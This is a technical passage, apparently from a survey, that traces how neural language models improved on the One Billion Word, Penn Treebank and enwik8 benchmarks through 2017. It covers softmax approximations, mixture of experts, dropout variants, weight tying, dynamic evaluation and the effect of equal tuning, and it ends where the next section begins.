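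The 5-gram also seems to have made the effect of network size look smaller. In the experiments of Ji and colleagues, going from 1,024 to 2,048 units lowered perplexity by 13% for the networks alone, from 78.4 to 68.3, but only by 8% for networks mixed with a 5-gram, from 47.6 to 43.9. The comparison is rough because the networks tested alone had a vocabulary of a million words, while those in the mixture had 64,000. Still, a 5-gram probably already covers some of what a larger network learns.

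Williams and colleagues also varied the amount of training text, drawing on 8 billion words of their own and testing on transcripts of TED talks. A network with 2,048 units stopped improving at about 4 billion words, and they concluded that only a larger network would benefit from more. They estimated that a 5-gram model would never get below a perplexity of about 73 on this test with any amount of text. A network with 8,192 units reached 57.5 after training on a billion words selected for their resemblance to talks. Selecting text this way lowered the 5-gram's perplexity by about 15%, which was not enough to match the network.

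### The cost of 793,471 words

Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google wanted networks that predicted the full vocabulary without needing an n-gram model. The obstacle was the amount of computation in the softmax. To predict one word, their largest LSTM had to multiply 1,024 numbers by the corresponding weights for each of 793,471 words, which takes 813 million multiplications. The LSTM layers needed only 151 million. The imbalance was far greater in the smallest network, where the softmax needed 406 million multiplications and the LSTM layers needed 2.4 million.

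Importance sampling reduces this cost during training by estimating the softmax's denominator, the sum of exp(z) over all words, from a random sample. If word w has a probability q(w) of entering the sample at each draw, then

Σ exp(z_w) = average over draws of exp(z_w) / q(w)

For the three-word vocabulary with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exact sum is 7.39 + 2.72 + 1.00 = 11.11. If the words are drawn with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, dividing each term by its probability gives ratios of 14.78, 9.06 and 5.00. Their average over many draws is 0.5 × 14.78 + 0.3 × 9.06 + 0.2 × 5.00 = 11.11, the same as the exact sum. Dividing by q(w) keeps frequent words from counting too heavily just because they are drawn more often. A finite sample gives only an approximation, which becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

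At each training step the network made 2,560 predictions, one for each of 20 words in 128 streams of text. Jozefowicz and colleagues drew 8,192 words per step and shared them among all the predictions. Each prediction then became a choice between the true next word and 8,192 alternatives, instead of among all 793,471 words in the vocabulary, so the output layer needed about 97 times fewer multiplications. The saving applies only to training, because the network must still sum over the whole vocabulary when measuring perplexity to make its probabilities add up to 1.

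The choice of sampling method also affected the final score. Williams and colleagues had used noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the network to classify each candidate separately as the real next word or a random one. Jozefowicz and colleagues compared it with importance sampling on an LSTM with 2,048 units. After one pass through the training text, the perplexity was 97 with noise-contrastive estimation and 60 with importance sampling. After 50 passes, it was 46.1 and 43.7 respectively, a difference of 5%.

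Another solution takes advantage of the fact that a few words make up most of any text. Grave, Joulin and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs*, let the network choose first among the frequent words and a handful of groups of rarer words. If it chooses a group, it then chooses a word within it:

P(rare word) = P(group) × P(word | group)

Words in the rare groups also get shorter lists of weights, since there are too few examples to learn long ones. This method, adaptive softmax, saves computation in both training and testing. With it, an LSTM with 2,048 units reached a perplexity of 43.9 in less than three days on one GPU. A similar network by Jozefowicz and colleagues had needed 34 hours on 32 GPUs to reach 43.7.

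### What counts as size

A projection layer allowed Jozefowicz and colleagues to enlarge the network's memory without enlarging everything connected to it. In an LSTM with 2,048 memory cells, for example, this layer compresses the 2,048 output values to 512. Only these 512 numbers go to the softmax and back to the gates at the next step. The three gates and the new material each need weights from the p numbers of the input and the p numbers of the previous output to all n cells, and the projection itself needs n × p weights:

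weights in one LSTM layer = 4 × n × 2p + n × p = 9 × n × p

A recurrent layer with 8,192 cells and a projection to 1,024 numbers has 75 million weights, and two such layers have 151 million. Without the projection, and with inputs as wide as the state, a single layer would have 537 million weights, and the softmax would have 6.5 billion instead of 0.8 billion.

The other parameters are in two word tables, one for the inputs and one for the softmax. With 512 numbers per word, the tables have 2 × 793,471 × 512, or 813 million, parameters. The results of Jozefowicz and colleagues show how little the total reveals about the recurrent part:

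| Model | Weights in the LSTM layers | All parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 cells, projection to 512 | 2.4 million | 0.82 billion | 54.1 |
| 1,024 cells, projection to 512 | 4.7 million | 0.82 billion | 48.2 |
| 2,048 cells, projection to 512 | 9.4 million | 0.83 billion | 43.7 |
| Two layers of 8,192 cells, projection to 1,024 | 151 million | 1.8 billion | 30.6 |
| The same, with character-based inputs | 151 million | 1.04 billion | 30.0 |
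| Ten LSTMs and the skip-gram model | | | 23.7 |

The first three rows are the clearest evidence on the effect of size, because the word tables stay the same. Doubling the state from 512 to 1,024 cells lowered perplexity by 11%, and doubling it again lowered it by 9%. Together, the two doublings lowered perplexity by about a fifth but increased the total number of parameters by less than 1%, so the total alone does not explain the improvement.

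Beyond 2,048 cells, the gain per doubling depends on whether one counts cells or weights. Going from the third row to the fourth lowered perplexity by 30%. The number of cells in all layers grew eightfold, from 2,048 to 16,384, which gives an average gain of 11% per doubling. The number of weights in the LSTM layers grew sixteenfold, which gives 8.5%. The returns to size therefore held steady when measured by cells but continued to shrink slowly when measured by weights. The large network also had a second layer, longer word vectors and more dropout, so neither figure measures the effect of size alone. In later work on fitted power laws, the result also depends on which parameters one includes.

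The same care is needed with the claim in the paper's abstract that the best single model improved perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 with 20 times fewer parameters. The ratio is correct, at about 19 (20 billion to 1.04 billion), but nearly all of the older model's parameters were weights for particular word sequences, and only a few of them affect any one prediction. A simple recurrent layer with 1,024 units has about a million state-to-state weights, while the new model's LSTM layers had 151 million. The recurrent part of the model had therefore grown more than a hundredfold. The result shows that a large recurrent network is a better use of parameters than a huge table of word sequences, not that smaller networks predict better.

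### Letters, dropout and three weeks of training

Character-based inputs account for the drop from 1.8 billion to 1.04 billion parameters in the table. Jozefowicz and colleagues replaced the stored list of numbers for each input word with a small convolutional network that calculates the list from the word's spelling. It passes 4,096 learned filters over the letters. Each filter responds to a short pattern, such as a common ending, and the network keeps each filter's strongest response. Further layers turn these 4,096 values into the input for the LSTM. The change cut the parameters for input words from 820 million to 72 million and slightly improved perplexity, from 30.6 to 30.0.

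A network of this kind can also process words it has never seen. For the misspelling "incerdible", the known word with the most similar vector was "incredible". When Jozefowicz and colleagues also calculated the output softmax weights from the letters, perplexity rose to 39.8, because words such as "cat" and "car" look alike but occur in different contexts. Giving each word 128 adjustable numbers of its own lowered perplexity to 35.8. Having a small LSTM spell out the next word letter by letter did worse, with a perplexity of 47.9. The recurrent network that read the text was already trained and did not change in these experiments, so the differences came entirely from how the models turned its state into probabilities.

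Dropout was surprisingly important for a corpus of this size. A dropout rate of 50% reduced the perplexity of a single-layer LSTM with 8,192 cells from 37.9 to 32.2. This 15% reduction was larger than that from either doubling of the smaller networks. Even a network with 2,048 cells overfitted when trained long enough without dropout. When the researchers reduced the vocabulary to 100,000 words, the gap between training and test perplexity narrowed. They inferred that the full model had too many parameters for rare words, many of which occur only a few times in the training text.

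The benefit of a larger network therefore depended on dropout. Without dropout, the 8,192-cell network improved on the 2,048-cell network by only 13%, although its LSTM layer had about sixteen times as many weights. With dropout, it improved by 26%.

Training the best model took three weeks on 32 GPUs, or about 1.8 GPU-years. Perplexity reached 35 after five days and 32.5 after ten. The smaller LSTM with 2,048 cells beat the previous single-model record of 51.3 in two hours. Jozefowicz and colleagues reported that their best models were the largest that fitted into a GPU's memory. Hardware therefore limited the size of the networks, and the results gave no indication that a larger one would not have done better.

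"Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling" also compares how well the best LSTM and the Kneser-Ney model predicted words of different frequencies. When the test words were sorted by frequency into 25 groups of equal size, the LSTM did better in every group, and its advantage was particularly large for rare words. Its lower perplexity therefore did not come only from common words such as articles, although its better prediction of a rare name may reflect memory of news in the training data as much as understanding of the sentence.

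The record perplexity of 23.7 came from averaging ten LSTMs with the skip-gram model. Without it, the ten LSTMs scored 26.1, and the best single LSTM scored 30.0. Adding the Kneser-Ney model to the ten LSTMs instead gave 25.1. That was an improvement of only 4%, compared with 30% for the simple network of Ji and colleagues, because the better networks had already learned most of what a 5-gram model captures.

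### More parameters for the same computation

An ordinary LSTM uses every recurrent weight in every prediction, so doubling the weights doubles the computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, varied the two separately by placing a mixture of experts between two LSTM layers. A mixture of experts is a collection of small networks, only a few of which process any given word. In the first set of models, each expert had about a million weights, and a gating network selected four experts per word.

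The gating network calculates a score for each expert from the output of the first LSTM layer, adds a little random noise and keeps only the highest scores. It sets the others to minus infinity, so that the softmax turns them into weights of exactly zero. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the network keeps two, the weights are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. The output y of the layer is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs:

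y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the input, G(x)ᵢ is the weight of expert i, and Eᵢ(x) is its output. The computer can skip every expert with a weight of zero, so a layer with 4,096 experts takes hardly more computation than a layer with four.

Without a constraint, the gating network sends most words to the same few experts. Those experts then receive more training, so the network selects them even more often. Shazeer and colleagues counteracted this by adding a penalty for unequal use to the training loss. In a model with 256 experts, the penalty reduced the busiest expert's load from about 18 times the average to 1.14 times, and perplexity fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

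The main results make it possible to compare models with equal computation and models with nearly equal numbers of parameters. The counts leave out the word tables and the softmax, and all scores come after ten passes through the training text:

| Model | Parameters | Multiplications per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 8.4 million | 8.4 million | 45.0 |
| 32 experts | 38 million | 8.4 million | 39.7 |
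| 256 experts | 273 million | 8.6 million | 35.7 |
| 1,024 experts | 1.08 billion | 8.5 million | 34.6 |
| 4,096 experts | 4.30 billion | 8.9 million | 34.1 |
| 1,024 larger experts | 4.31 billion | 33.8 million | 31.3 |
| 256 still larger experts | 4.37 billion | 142.7 million | 28.0 |
| Two-layer LSTM from 2016 | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 |

With computation per word almost constant, increasing the number of experts from four to 4,096 lowered perplexity by 24%. Most of this gain came from the first 256 experts, and going from 1,024 to 4,096 lowered perplexity by only 1.4%. With the number of parameters held at about 4.3 billion, quadrupling the computation lowered perplexity by 8%, and roughly quadrupling it again lowered perplexity by a further 11%. On this corpus, the benefit of adding parameters levelled off before the benefit of adding computation did.

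After ten passes over the training data, the model with 4,096 experts performed slightly better than the two-layer LSTM while using 6% of the computation per word. Shazeer and colleagues stopped training after ten passes to save time, whereas the LSTM continued to improve, reaching its final perplexity of 30.6 after about 100. Their most computationally intensive model reached 28.0 after 47 hours of training, which was better than anything the LSTM achieved in three weeks on the same number of GPUs.

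### Fewer weights, and no recurrence

An LSTM also needs less computation if its recurrent layers have fewer weights. *Factorization tricks for LSTM networks* (Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, 2017) describes two ways to reduce the weights in the two-layer LSTM from 151 million to about 50 million. One replaces the large matrix of gate weights with the product of two narrow matrices. The other divides each layer into four independent groups. Both smaller networks trained about twice as fast as the full one, processing 41,000 to 43,000 words per second instead of 20,300.

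The first version of Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's paper reported a perplexity of 23.36 for a single network, which would have been a record by a wide margin. In a corrected version of February 2018, they acknowledged problems with the earlier versions and no longer claimed a record. The figure still appears in other papers' tables of results, but it should not count as part of the benchmark's history.

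One of those tables is in the work of Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, who did without recurrence altogether. Each layer of their network combines a few neighboring positions, and stacking layers widens the view to a fixed number of preceding words. If X is the input to a layer, its output is

(X ∗ W + b) × σ(X ∗ V + c)

where ∗ means sliding a grid of learned weights along the text. The second factor lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate, much like the output gate of an LSTM. Since no position has to wait for the state from the previous one, a GPU can process all the words of a training sentence at the same time.

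With the adaptive softmax and one GPU each, the convolutional network scored 38.1 and a two-layer LSTM scored 39.8. The largest convolutional network reached 31.9 after two weeks on eight GPUs. This was 4% worse than the large LSTM's 30.6 but took a sixth of the GPU time, though on a newer type of GPU. Dauphin and colleagues found that widening the context beyond about 20 words helped little. This is unsurprising in a corpus of shuffled sentences and consistent with the short memory that *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* measured in LSTMs. A large network without recurrence could therefore come close to the low scores of 2016.

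### How much each change contributed

Percentage changes in perplexity are awkward to add, so the table below converts the most controlled comparisons into bits per word. The first four rows and the last two come from Jozefowicz and colleagues, except for the ten-pass score. That score and the mixture-of-experts results come from Shazeer and colleagues.

| Change | Perplexity | Bits saved per word |
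|---|---|---|
| LSTM state from 512 to 1,024 cells | 54.1 to 48.2 | 0.17 |
| LSTM state from 1,024 to 2,048 cells | 48.2 to 43.7 | 0.14 |
| Dropout in a layer of 8,192 cells | 37.9 to 32.2 | 0.24 |
| About 100 passes instead of 10, two-layer LSTM | 34.7 to 30.6 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 experts instead of 4, equal computation | 45.0 to 34.1 | 0.40 |
| Average of ten LSTMs instead of the best one | 30.0 to 26.1 | 0.20 |
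| Skip-gram model added to the ten LSTMs | 26.1 to 23.7 | 0.14 |

The drop in perplexity from the Kneser-Ney model's 67.6 to the record of 23.7 equals 1.51 bits per word. Averaging the ten LSTMs and adding the skip-gram model account for 0.34 bits, a little over a fifth of the total. The drop between the single-model records of 51.3 and 30.0 equals 0.77 bits, but the contribution of each change is harder to separate because Jozefowicz and colleagues replaced simple recurrent units with LSTMs, enlarged the network and changed the training at the same time. They estimated that a simple recurrent network of comparable size would have scored about 5 points worse than an LSTM.

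Training alone could make a large difference. Ji and colleagues cite a 512-unit LSTM that Quoc Le, Navdeep Jaitly and Geoffrey Hinton trained in 2015 for about 60 hours on 32 machines without GPUs. Its perplexity was 68.8. A year later, the 512-cell LSTM in the table above scored 54.1. The vocabularies and some design details differed, but the gap of 0.35 bits is larger than the gain from quadrupling the state. Comparing a large network from 2016 with a small one from 2015 would therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

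The effect of more text cannot be seen on a benchmark with a fixed training set. Shazeer and colleagues examined it on a corpus of about 100 billion words from Google's internal collection of news, prepared in the same way. They tested each network after it had read 10 billion words and again after 100 billion. The count model had a slight advantage, with 13 billion and 130 billion. Because the test text is different, the scores are comparable only with each other:

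| Model | About 10 billion words | About 100 billion words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 67.1 | 45.3 | −32% |
| LSTM without experts | 54.5 | 47.0 | −14% |
| LSTM with 256 experts | 42.8 | 35.3 | −18% |
| LSTM with 65,536 experts | 38.2 | 28.9 | −24% |

The more parameters a network had, the more it gained from additional text. The LSTM without experts had only 8.4 million parameters outside its embedding and softmax layers, and with the full corpus it fell behind the Kneser-Ney model, which stored 76 billion. Going from 256 to 65,536 experts lowered perplexity by 11% after 10 billion words and by 18% after 100 billion. Doubling the number to 131,072 experts, for a total of 137 billion parameters, raised perplexity slightly, to 29.2. Shazeer and colleagues suggest that each word then used too small a fraction of the network.

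## How scores on Penn Treebank and enwik8 improved

On the Penn Treebank, perplexity fell from 124.7 for a plain recurrent network in 2012 to 54.4 for the best network of 2017, a saving of 1.2 bits per word. Larger networks explain little of this. The best network of 2017 had a third as many parameters as the best of 2014, and Graves's LSTM of 2013, with 54 million weights, did no better than the plain network with 6 million. These scores are for single networks whose weights stay fixed during the test:

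| Network | Year | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 2012 | 6 million | 124.7 |
| LSTM with random noise on its weights | 2013 | 54 million | 126 |
| Small LSTM without dropout | 2014 | 4.7 million | 114.5 |
| Large LSTM with dropout | 2014 | 66 million | 78.4 |
| The same with variational dropout | 2015 | 66 million | 73.4 |
| The same with tied word vectors and a new loss | 2016 | 51 million | 68.5 |
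| Recurrent highway network | 2016 | 23 million | 65.4 |
| Cell found by automated search | 2016 | 54 million | 62.4 |
| Standard LSTM, automatically tuned | 2017 | 24 million | 58.3 |
| AWD-LSTM | 2017 | 24 million | 57.3 |
| AWD-LSTM with a mixture of softmaxes | 2017 | 22 million | 54.4 |

### Dropout

Before 2014, researchers kept their Penn Treebank networks small because large ones overfitted. The best LSTM trained without dropout in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) had only two layers of 200 units. Dropout was already standard in networks without recurrence, but it worked badly in recurrent ones. If a network switches off a random half of its units at every word, each unit has only about a one in a thousand chance of staying on for ten words in a row, so the network's state cannot hold information for long.

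Zaremba and colleagues therefore applied dropout only to the connections from the word to the first layer, between layers, and from the last layer to the output. They left the connections from one word to the next intact. In a two-layer network, information passes through dropout three times on its way from a word to a prediction, no matter how many words separate them.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended dropout to recurrent connections. Their variational dropout randomly chooses which units to drop once per stretch of text, so the remaining units can carry information through it without interruption. They derived the method by treating the weights as random variables. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every word, so one random draw of the weights corresponds to one choice of units for the whole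 stretch. The method also drops all occurrences of a word together, so dropping "the" from "the dog chased the cat" removes it in both places.

Their comparison of two network sizes shows how closely the benefit of size depended on dropout:

| Training method | Two layers of 650 units (20 million parameters) | Two layers of 1,500 units (66 million) |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, stopped early | 121.7 | 127.4 |
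| Dropout on upward connections only | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Variational dropout | 78.6 | 73.4 |

The larger network was worse than the smaller one without dropout but better with variational dropout. Even then, tripling the parameters reduced the loss by only 0.10 bits per word, while variational dropout reduced the larger network's loss by 0.80 bits. Gal and Ghahramani got a small part of that 0.80-bit reduction by making each test prediction 1,000 times with different units switched off and averaging the results, which lowered the larger network's perplexity from 75.2 to 73.4.

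*Zoneout* (2016) describes a variant of dropout in which random units keep their previous values instead of going to zero. Adding it to the large LSTM of Zaremba and colleagues lowered perplexity from 78.4 to 77.4. *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) proposes dropping units in the recurrent connections while preserving the long-term memory.

### One table of word vectors instead of two

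An LSTM with 1,500 units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words stores one table of 15 million numbers for reading words and another of the same size for predicting them. In 2016 two groups independently proposed weight tying, which uses a single table for both. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) reported that tying the tables of the large LSTM from 2014 reduced its parameters from 66 to 51 million and its test perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3. Training perplexity rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so the network was memorizing less.

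Sharing one table for input and output vectors also gives rare words more training. With separate tables, a word's input vector changes only when the word occurs in the text, but every output vector changes at each prediction because each correction affects every word's score. With a shared table, the vectors of rare words are also updated at every prediction.

Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, reached the same idea through a new training loss. The usual loss treats every wrong word as equally wrong. Theirs adds a second target that gives some probability to words with similar vectors, so if the next word is "august", the network also gets some credit for "july". They showed mathematically and in a small experiment that this loss makes the two tables more similar, which is a reason to merge them.

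The two changes together greatly improved small networks. With variational dropout, a shared table and the new loss, a network with two layers of 200 units and about 2.7 million parameters scored 82.7. Zaremba and colleagues had obtained the same score with 650 units per layer and 20 million parameters. Larger networks still did better with these improvements. Inan and colleagues scored 73.2 with 650 units per layer and 68.5 with 1,500.

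### Deeper steps and automated design

An LSTM layer updates its state once per word. Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Highway Networks*, let the network revise its state up to ten times before it reads the next word. Revision number l changes the state s as follows:

sₗ = tₗ × hₗ + (1 − tₗ) × sₗ₋₁

Here h is the proposed new content and t is a gate between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the old state passes through almost unchanged, which keeps such a deep network trainable. Each revision has its own weights, so with the total fixed at 32 million parameters, the state shrank from 1,275 units at depth one to 830 at depth ten.

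Greater depth does not fully explain the drop in perplexity from 90.6 to 65.4, although Zilly and colleagues credit it alone in their abstract. Reaching 65.4 also required a weaker penalty on large weights, and the networks of different depths all used the same training settings, which may have suited the deep ones better. Zilly and colleagues describe a highway network of depth one as essentially a basic LSTM. A one-layer LSTM with gates coupled in the same way later scored 59.6 with 10 million parameters, so the 90.6 probably reflects poor settings more than lack of depth.

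Barret Zoph and Quoc Le (2016) used a program to design the recurrent cell. The program generated cells, received a reward based on how well each one predicted text, and learned to generate better ones. The best of thousands of candidates was much more complicated than an LSTM. It reached a perplexity of 64.0 on Penn Treebank with 25 million parameters and 62.4 with 54 million.

### The return of the plain LSTM

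The next records again came from the ordinary LSTM. In *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) trained a three-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters. They called it AWD-LSTM after two of their changes to training, averaging and weight dropping.

Weight dropping switches off individual connections instead of units. Before reading a stretch of text, the program sets a random half of the state-to-state weights to zero and keeps them at zero until the stretch ends. The LSTM's equations do not change, so the network can run on the fast LSTM code that graphics-card makers supply.

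Each step of gradient descent uses a small sample of text, so the weights eventually move around a good solution without settling on it. Averaging the weights over many successive steps usually gives a result closer to that solution than the weights from any single step. Merity and colleagues started averaging once perplexity on the validation text had failed to improve for several checks in a row.

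AWD-LSTM's training also varied the length of the stretches of text. If every stretch is ten words long, every tenth word starts a stretch on every pass, and its corrections never reach earlier words. Random lengths, usually around 70 words, move the boundaries on each pass. Two more penalties discouraged large values in the network's state and large changes in that state from one word to the next. With settings chosen by trial and error, the model reached a perplexity of 57.3. It remained in wide use for small corpora, as *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages* (2021) notes.

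The last step in the table changes the output. Zhilin Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a single softmax computes the scores of all 10,000 words from a few hundred numbers, which restricts the combinations of probabilities it can produce. Their network calculates several softmaxes from each state and takes a weighted average of them:

P(word) = Σₖ πₖ × Pₖ(word)

The weights π add up to 1 and depend on the text so far. This lowered perplexity to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters than AWD-LSTM.

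### enwik8

Graves's network for enwik8 had seven layers of 700 LSTM cells and about 21 million weights. It scored 1.67 bits per character (BPC) with fixed weights and 1.33 with dynamic evaluation, while the compression program that held the Hutter Prize at the time needed 1.28. Later networks improved on these results:

| Network | Parameters | BPC, fixed weights | BPC, dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
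| Seven-layer LSTM (2013) | 21 million | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Multiplicative LSTM without dropout | 20 million | 1.40 | |
| Recurrent highway network, depth 10 | 21 million | 1.30 | |
| The same, wider | 46 million | 1.27 | |
| Multiplicative LSTM with variational dropout | 22 million | 1.28 | |
| The same, wider | 46 million | 1.24 | 1.08 |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others because Graves split the file differently and used the same text for validation and the final scores.

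Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for Sequence Modelling*, designed their network to react more flexibly to each character. In an ordinary LSTM, the current character and the previous state make separate contributions, which the network adds together. The multiplicative LSTM first combines them by multiplication:

mₜ = (Wmx·xₜ) × (Wmh·hₜ₋₁)

The multiplicative LSTM uses an intermediate state, m, in place of the previous state when it computes its gates and new material. Each character has its own list of multipliers, which strengthen some parts of the state and weaken others. Giving each of the 205 byte values a full matrix of state-to-state weights would serve the same purpose, but a network with 1,900 units would need 740 million of these weights. The multiplicative LSTM needs only a quarter more recurrent weights than an ordinary LSTM.

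The multiplicative LSTM was designed to recover better after an unexpected character, and Krause and colleagues tested whether it did. On the 10% of characters that the networks predicted worst, it and a two-layer LSTM had similar losses, at 6.27 and 6.29 bits. On the characters immediately afterwards, the multiplicative LSTM's loss was 2.26 bits and the two-layer LSTM's was 2.48, a gap twice as large as their average gap of 0.11.

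The same work plots loss against the number of parameters, from about 3 to 20 million, for both designs. The multiplicative LSTM was better at every size. The plot is less useful for estimating the effect of size, because all networks of a given design used the same settings and stopped after four passes through the text. These early runs also used 95 million bytes for training and the last 5 million for testing, without the separate validation text used in later runs. At the largest size, the multiplicative LSTM scored 1.42. Variational dropout and other changes to training later brought a network of nearly the same size to 1.28, a bigger improvement than the difference between the two designs.

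About nine tenths of the total fall from 1.67 to 1.24 BPC occurred among networks with 20 to 22 million parameters. Doubling the parameters lowered the score by 0.04 BPC for the multiplicative LSTM and 0.03 for the highway network. These gains are not negligible, since at five or six characters per word, 0.04 BPC is about 0.2 bits per word, slightly more than the gain from doubling a small LSTM's state on the One Billion Word benchmark. Size therefore mattered more on enwik8 than on the Penn Treebank, though still much less than design and training.

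### Learning during the test

Dynamic evaluation and caches lower perplexity without changing how a network is trained. Both exploit the fact that a word is more likely to occur if it has recently appeared in the text.

In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017), the program divides the test text into segments of five words or 20 characters. It predicts the first segment with the trained weights and records the loss. Only then does it calculate the gradient of that loss and adjust the weights, and it predicts the second segment with the new weights. The rule for each adjustment is

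new weights = old weights − η × gradient + λ × (trained weights − old weights)

where η sets the speed of learning and λ pulls the weights back toward their trained values, so the effect of older segments gradually fades. The full method also takes larger steps for weights whose gradients were small in training. On a fairly ordinary LSTM, the simple version of dynamic evaluation from 2010 lowered Penn Treebank perplexity from 85.6 to 76.2, and the improved version lowered it to 71.7. On a copy of AWD-LSTM it went from 57.7 to 51.1.

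A neural cache, which Edouard Grave, Armand Joulin and Nicolas Usunier proposed in 2016, does not change the network's weights. After each word, it stores the state from which the network predicted that word and the word itself. To predict the next word, it compares the current state hₜ with every stored state hᵢ and gives each stored word a weight proportional to exp(ω × hₜ·hᵢ), where ω controls how strongly similarity affects the weight. In an invented example, the cache holds three entries, "jackal", "barked" and "jackal", with exponents of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the cache gives "jackal" a probability of about 0.76. If the network alone gives it 0.001 and the cache makes up a tenth of the final mixture, the final probability is 0.076, and the loss on that word falls from 10.0 to 3.7 bits.

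Adding a cache lowered AWD-LSTM's perplexity on Penn Treebank from 57.3 to 52.8. Caches work better for words than for characters because a cache cannot change how the network updates its state, and a single letter means little apart from its neighbors.

Both methods are legitimate, but they change what the score measures. With fixed weights, the score depends on what the network learned in training and what its state retains of the test text. With dynamic evaluation, it also depends on how quickly the network learns from the test text and how repetitive that text is. Dynamic evaluation reduced AWD-LSTM's perplexity by a third on WikiText-2, which consists of whole articles, compared with 11% on the Penn Treebank. It lowered the multiplicative LSTM's score by 0.16 BPC on enwik8, but by only 0.08 on text8, the version without markup.

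Krause and colleagues also tested how long the learning takes. On 10,000-character pieces of enwik8, dynamic evaluation had a clear advantage over fixed weights after a few hundred characters, and the advantage peaked after 2,000 to 3,000. On speeches in Spanish, which hardly appears in enwik8, the same network's advantage was much larger and kept growing. When the network generated a continuation of the Spanish text, the version with fixed weights soon switched to English, while the adapting version kept producing a mixture of real and invented Spanish words. The lower loss therefore reflects real learning, much of which took place during the test.

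Dynamic evaluation makes the comparison with compression programs fairer, as Graves argued. With it, the 2017 network scored 1.08, well below the old compression record of 1.28. But the network would not have won the Hutter Prize in this form, because its 46 million weights, at four bytes each, would take up 184 million bytes, more than the uncompressed text. The record-holder's 1.28 amounts to 16 million bytes, including the program.

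### The same tuning for every design

By 2017, each new design had set a record score using its own settings and code. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) examined how much of the improvement came from the designs themselves. It compared the standard LSTM, the recurrent highway network and the cell Zoph and Le found by automated search. It left out caches and dynamic evaluation, which can improve any of the three.

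Every network trained on the Penn Treebank had a budget of either 10 or 24 million parameters. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, three dropout rates (four for LSTMs with several layers), the penalty on large weights, and the division of parameters between the word vectors and the recurrent part. The tuner fitted a statistical model to the results so far, used it to estimate which settings were most likely to improve on the best result, trained a network with those settings, and repeated. It ran until the results appeared to stop improving, rather than for an equal number of trials per design.

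For one four-layer LSTM, this took about 1,500 trials. Trying every combination of five values for six settings would take 15,625 (the paper says nearly 8,000, apparently because it calculates 6⁵ instead of 5⁶). The best test perplexities were:

| Design | Published score | Tuned, 10 million parameters | Tuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 69.0 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
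| Cell found by automated search | 64.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 |

After tuning, the LSTM moved from last place in the published scores to first. Even with 10 million parameters, it beat the published scores of both newer designs. On WikiText-2, the larger tuned LSTM had a perplexity of 65.9, compared with 69.8 for Zoph and Le's cell and 75.6 for the highway network. Zoph and Le's program had designed the cell for the Penn Treebank, so its weaker result on WikiText-2 may mean that the design itself was overfitted.

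Melis and colleagues also estimated how much scores vary by chance. Retraining the best networks from different random starting weights changed Penn Treebank perplexity by about 0.4. Repeating a run with the same starting weights changed it almost as much, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. They considered a difference of 1.0 reliable after also allowing for the limited size of the test text. The LSTM beat the highway network by much more than that and the searched cell by only slightly more.

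Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers but tested the highway network only at depth five, although its published record used depth ten. The LSTM's extra configurations do not explain the result on the Penn Treebank, where even the worst LSTM at each size clearly beat the highway network and at least matched the searched cell. The researchers concede that their setup might favor LSTMs in some other way, but think it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it carefully, leaving less to gain.

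The evidence is weaker on enwik8 because training stopped after 14 passes. At the larger size, the LSTM and the highway network both scored 1.30, and the searched cell scored 1.33. The published highway network had trained for about ten times as long and reached 1.27.

In further tests on the Penn Treebank, removing variational dropout raised the best LSTM's perplexity from 58.3 to 64.5, and untying its word vectors instead raised it to 63.2. Removing variational dropout from the best highway network raised its perplexity by 9.5 points. Replacing variational dropout with the method from *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* made the larger LSTM worse and the larger highway network slightly better. Variational dropout and tied word vectors, the two main training techniques, each affected the LSTM's perplexity more than the choice among the three designs did.

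### What a falling record proves

A new record does not show how much of the improvement came from the design, the settings or the effort spent. Researchers usually tune their own design and copy the scores of older ones from earlier papers, which gives the newer design an advantage even if it is no better. The effect can be large. When Krause, Murray and colleagues trained a rival network with settings close to those of their multiplicative LSTM, it scored 1.53 BPC on enwik8, although its inventors had reported a better score of 1.44 with fewer parameters.

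The improvement in prediction was nevertheless real. AWD-LSTM is independent evidence, because Merity and colleagues reached almost the same perplexity as the tuned LSTM with a different training method and no automatic search. Between 2014 and 2017, better training lowered the perplexity of a standard LSTM, a design from the 1990s, from 78.4 to 58.3, or by 0.43 bits per word, while its parameters fell from 66 million to 24 million.

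For the same reason, these scores provide very little evidence about scaling. With equal tuning, increasing the parameter count from 10 to 24 million lowered the best LSTM's perplexity by 1.3 points, or 0.03 bits per word, barely above the threshold for a reliable difference.

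## Learning curves and the distance to human prediction

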